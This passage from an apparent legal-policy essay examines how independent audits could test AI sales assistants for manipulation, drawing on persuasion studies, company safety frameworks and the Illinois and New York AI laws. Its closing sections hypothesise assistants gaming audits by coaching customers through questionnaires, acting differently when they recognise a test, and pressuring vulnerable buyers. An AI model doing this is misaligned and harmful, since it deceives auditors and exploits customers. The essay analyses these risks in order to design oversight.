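The study covers only part of the first of the four tests. Its cards argued for one side, so they were not a neutral baseline, and comparing the chatbot with a plain leaflet might have revealed a larger effect. In the health experiments, the cards contained invented reviews of food supplements and were so persuasive that the chatbot without manipulative instructions did no better. The same chatbot can therefore look harmless or alarming depending on the leaflet it is compared with, and a deployer that writes its own leaflet can control how harmful its chatbot appears.

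Akbulut and colleagues also recorded people's choices straight after the conversation, so they could not count later reversals, and they left tests on vulnerable groups to future research. They came closer to measuring suitability, because they asked participants in the financial experiments how they felt about risk. An auditor could use such answers to judge whether the risky fund suited each person, but would have to collect them before the conversation. These participants answered after the chatbot had spent several minutes arguing about risk, which may have changed their answers.

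Their results also varied widely between topics and countries. Twenty-two of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries showed a significant difference. An audit of how a system sells bonds in Britain is therefore weak evidence of how it sells supplements in India.

Benchmarks are cheaper because they need no human participants. DarkBench sends a model single prompts and checks its replies for manipulative design patterns, such as flattery and tactics to keep the user talking. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which the research group FAR.AI published in 2025, checks whether a model tries to persuade a simulated user, including on harmful topics. Both can detect when a model does something it shouldn't, but they can't measure consent because no real person makes a decision.

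### Company thresholds

Google DeepMind uses its human studies to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. It added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably cause severe harm on a large scale by doing so. The company calls this threshold exploratory.

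Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model was more effective than the non-AI material but not significantly more effective than earlier models. Comparing a new model with earlier ones helps to spot sudden jumps, but it would not reassure Ruth, because both the old and new models could be selling bonds to people who should refuse them.

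The threshold also leaves much to the company's judgment. When a model triggers an early warning, the company may move the warning level if it considers the risk acceptable and the threshold still distant. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomed the latest version overall but criticised its limited accountability to outsiders.

Companies disagree about whether to have such a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Three months later, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) listed persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of frontier risk. OpenAI's choice is defensible if its framework is only for catastrophes, since ordinary selling rarely causes one, but then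 somebody else has to check ordinary selling.

### What Illinois and New York require

Illinois's new AI safety law will require annual independent audits of large AI developers starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the first American law to require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

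These audits will rarely concern consent. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as help with a weapon or an unsupervised crime. The covered conduct closest to manipulation is theft by false pretense, but Ruth's assistant may have told her nothing false. If ten million customers each lost $200 on a bad bond, the losses would total $2 billion, but it would be hard to count ten million separate purchases as a single incident.

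The act also applies to companies that train very large models. Ruth's deployer may only license a model from one of them, in which case the act doesn't require anything of the deployer. Developers must file incident reports about some deception by a model, but only when it is aimed at the developer.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Earlier drafts included outside audits, but legislators dropped them from the final version (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

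A large developer could voluntarily promise in its published safety framework to test for manipulation. Both states require large developers to follow these frameworks, so an Illinois auditor might check that it did the testing. The developer could argue that this part of its framework goes beyond what the act covers. It could also delete the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification.

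Illinois's rules about auditors are a more useful model. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, and the developer has to publish the report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days. An auditor of consent would also need the power to control which customers get the leaflet, because documents can't show what customers would have done without the assistant.

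### What a fail and a pass should do in law

If an assistant failed the audit, that result could substitute for proof of the second element of the presumption of undue influence, a transaction that calls for explanation. A customer would still have to prove that she relied on the assistant, but she would not have to show that her own purchase was unusual, because the auditor would have shown that the sales as a whole were. The deployer would then have to explain how it made the sale to her.

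That helps with purchases large enough to sue over. For the £40 losses, a regulator could order the deployer to offer every unsuited buyer a refund. In the worked example, about one in ten of these buyers would have bought from the leaflet anyway, so the deployer would refund some sales it might have made fairly. That seems tolerable because the remedy would be accurate for the other nine, and buyers who like their bonds could keep them.

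The case for rewarding deployers that pass an audit comes from the law on bank lending. In the House of Lords, Lord Bingham wanted the minimum steps for lenders to be "clear, simple and practically operable". He accepted that the steps could not eliminate the risk that a husband had coerced his wife, only reduce it to a level at which the bank could properly go ahead. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbour. A deployer could argue that a good audit reduces risk in the same way, and that no company can guarantee more.

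But the deployer is in the husband's position, not the bank's, and a bank's precautions never excused the husband. An outside seller that pays the deployer to recommend its bond is closer to the bank's position. If judges treated such sellers as they treat lenders, a seller could protect itself by checking that the assistant had recently passed an independent audit for that kind of product.

A pass should count as evidence for the deployer. Suppose misuse is less common among systems that pass an audit than among those that fail. Evidence as strong as Ruth's in the earlier illustration would then lead to these results.

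| Audit result | Chance of misuse before Ruth's evidence | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1% | 17% |
| No audit | 5% | 51% |
| Fail | 20% | 83% |

If the assistant passes the audit, Ruth would need stronger evidence than the size of the purchase and her reliance on the assistant. She might find it in the transcripts, which the deployer should still have to produce for a purchase this large. For small purchases, passing the audit could reasonably end the matter, because the audit has already settled the question a court would have to decide.

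If audits are voluntary, deployers need some reward of this kind, since otherwise an audit could only hurt them. Even with a reward, a company that expects to fail will decline the audit, so legislators would have to make audits compulsory for assistants that both advise people and sell to them, or let judges treat a refusal as a failed audit.

### How a pass can mislead

Once passing the audit is valuable, deployers will train their systems to pass it. Some of the resulting changes would be welcome, such as no longer offering the bond to people who need their money next year. But the assistant could also improve only its score, by coaching customers through the suitability questionnaire until the bond appeared to suit them or by encouraging hesitant buyers to hold out until the waiting period ended. An auditor can prevent some of this by collecting the questionnaire answers before the assistant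 mentions a product and by changing the planted offers every year.

The system might also behave differently when it recognises a test. In Google DeepMind's November 2025 tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven challenges in situational awareness, a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own setting. Later models may well do better. A staged conversation with an actor playing a lonely widow is the easiest kind of test to recognise. An audit of real sales is much harder to recognise, because the sales are ordinary ones and the auditor can choose which to count after they have happened.

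Even an honestly conducted test covers only the version the auditor examined. A deployer could change the assistant's instructions the following week, so a pass should lapse when the model, the instructions or the commissions change in any important way. The conversations in the study by Akbulut and colleagues could be as short as five exchanges. El-Sayed and colleagues had warned that long relationships allow persuasion in small steps that people may not notice. An audit that starts on the day of the sale would miss persuasion that began two years earlier.

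A good average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose an assistant is no more persuasive than the leaflet for 98% of customers, but gets 90% of the other 2% to accept whether or not the bond suits them. The ratio for all customers falls only from 6 to 4.7, so an auditor who allowed it to fall by a quarter would pass the system. If there were 10,000 customers, the bond would be unsuitable for 160 of the 200 vulnerable people in that 2%, and 144 of those 160 would buy it, compared with about 8 if they had been given the leaflet.

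The fourth measure would expose this at once if the auditor knew which people to compare. But a system may learn to recognise a weakness no one has thought to list, such as the way people write when they can't sleep. The auditor could use another program to search the sales for any group with an unusually high acceptance rate, then repeat the test on new customers to rule out a coincidence. That search would find a common weakness more easily than a rare one.

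If Ruth is one of the 144, the deployer's certificate is accurate and she still has a good claim. Any law that gives legal effect to passing the audit should therefore preserve her right to bring that claim. The RAISE Act has suitable wording, which provides that its duties do not limit rights or remedies under existing law.
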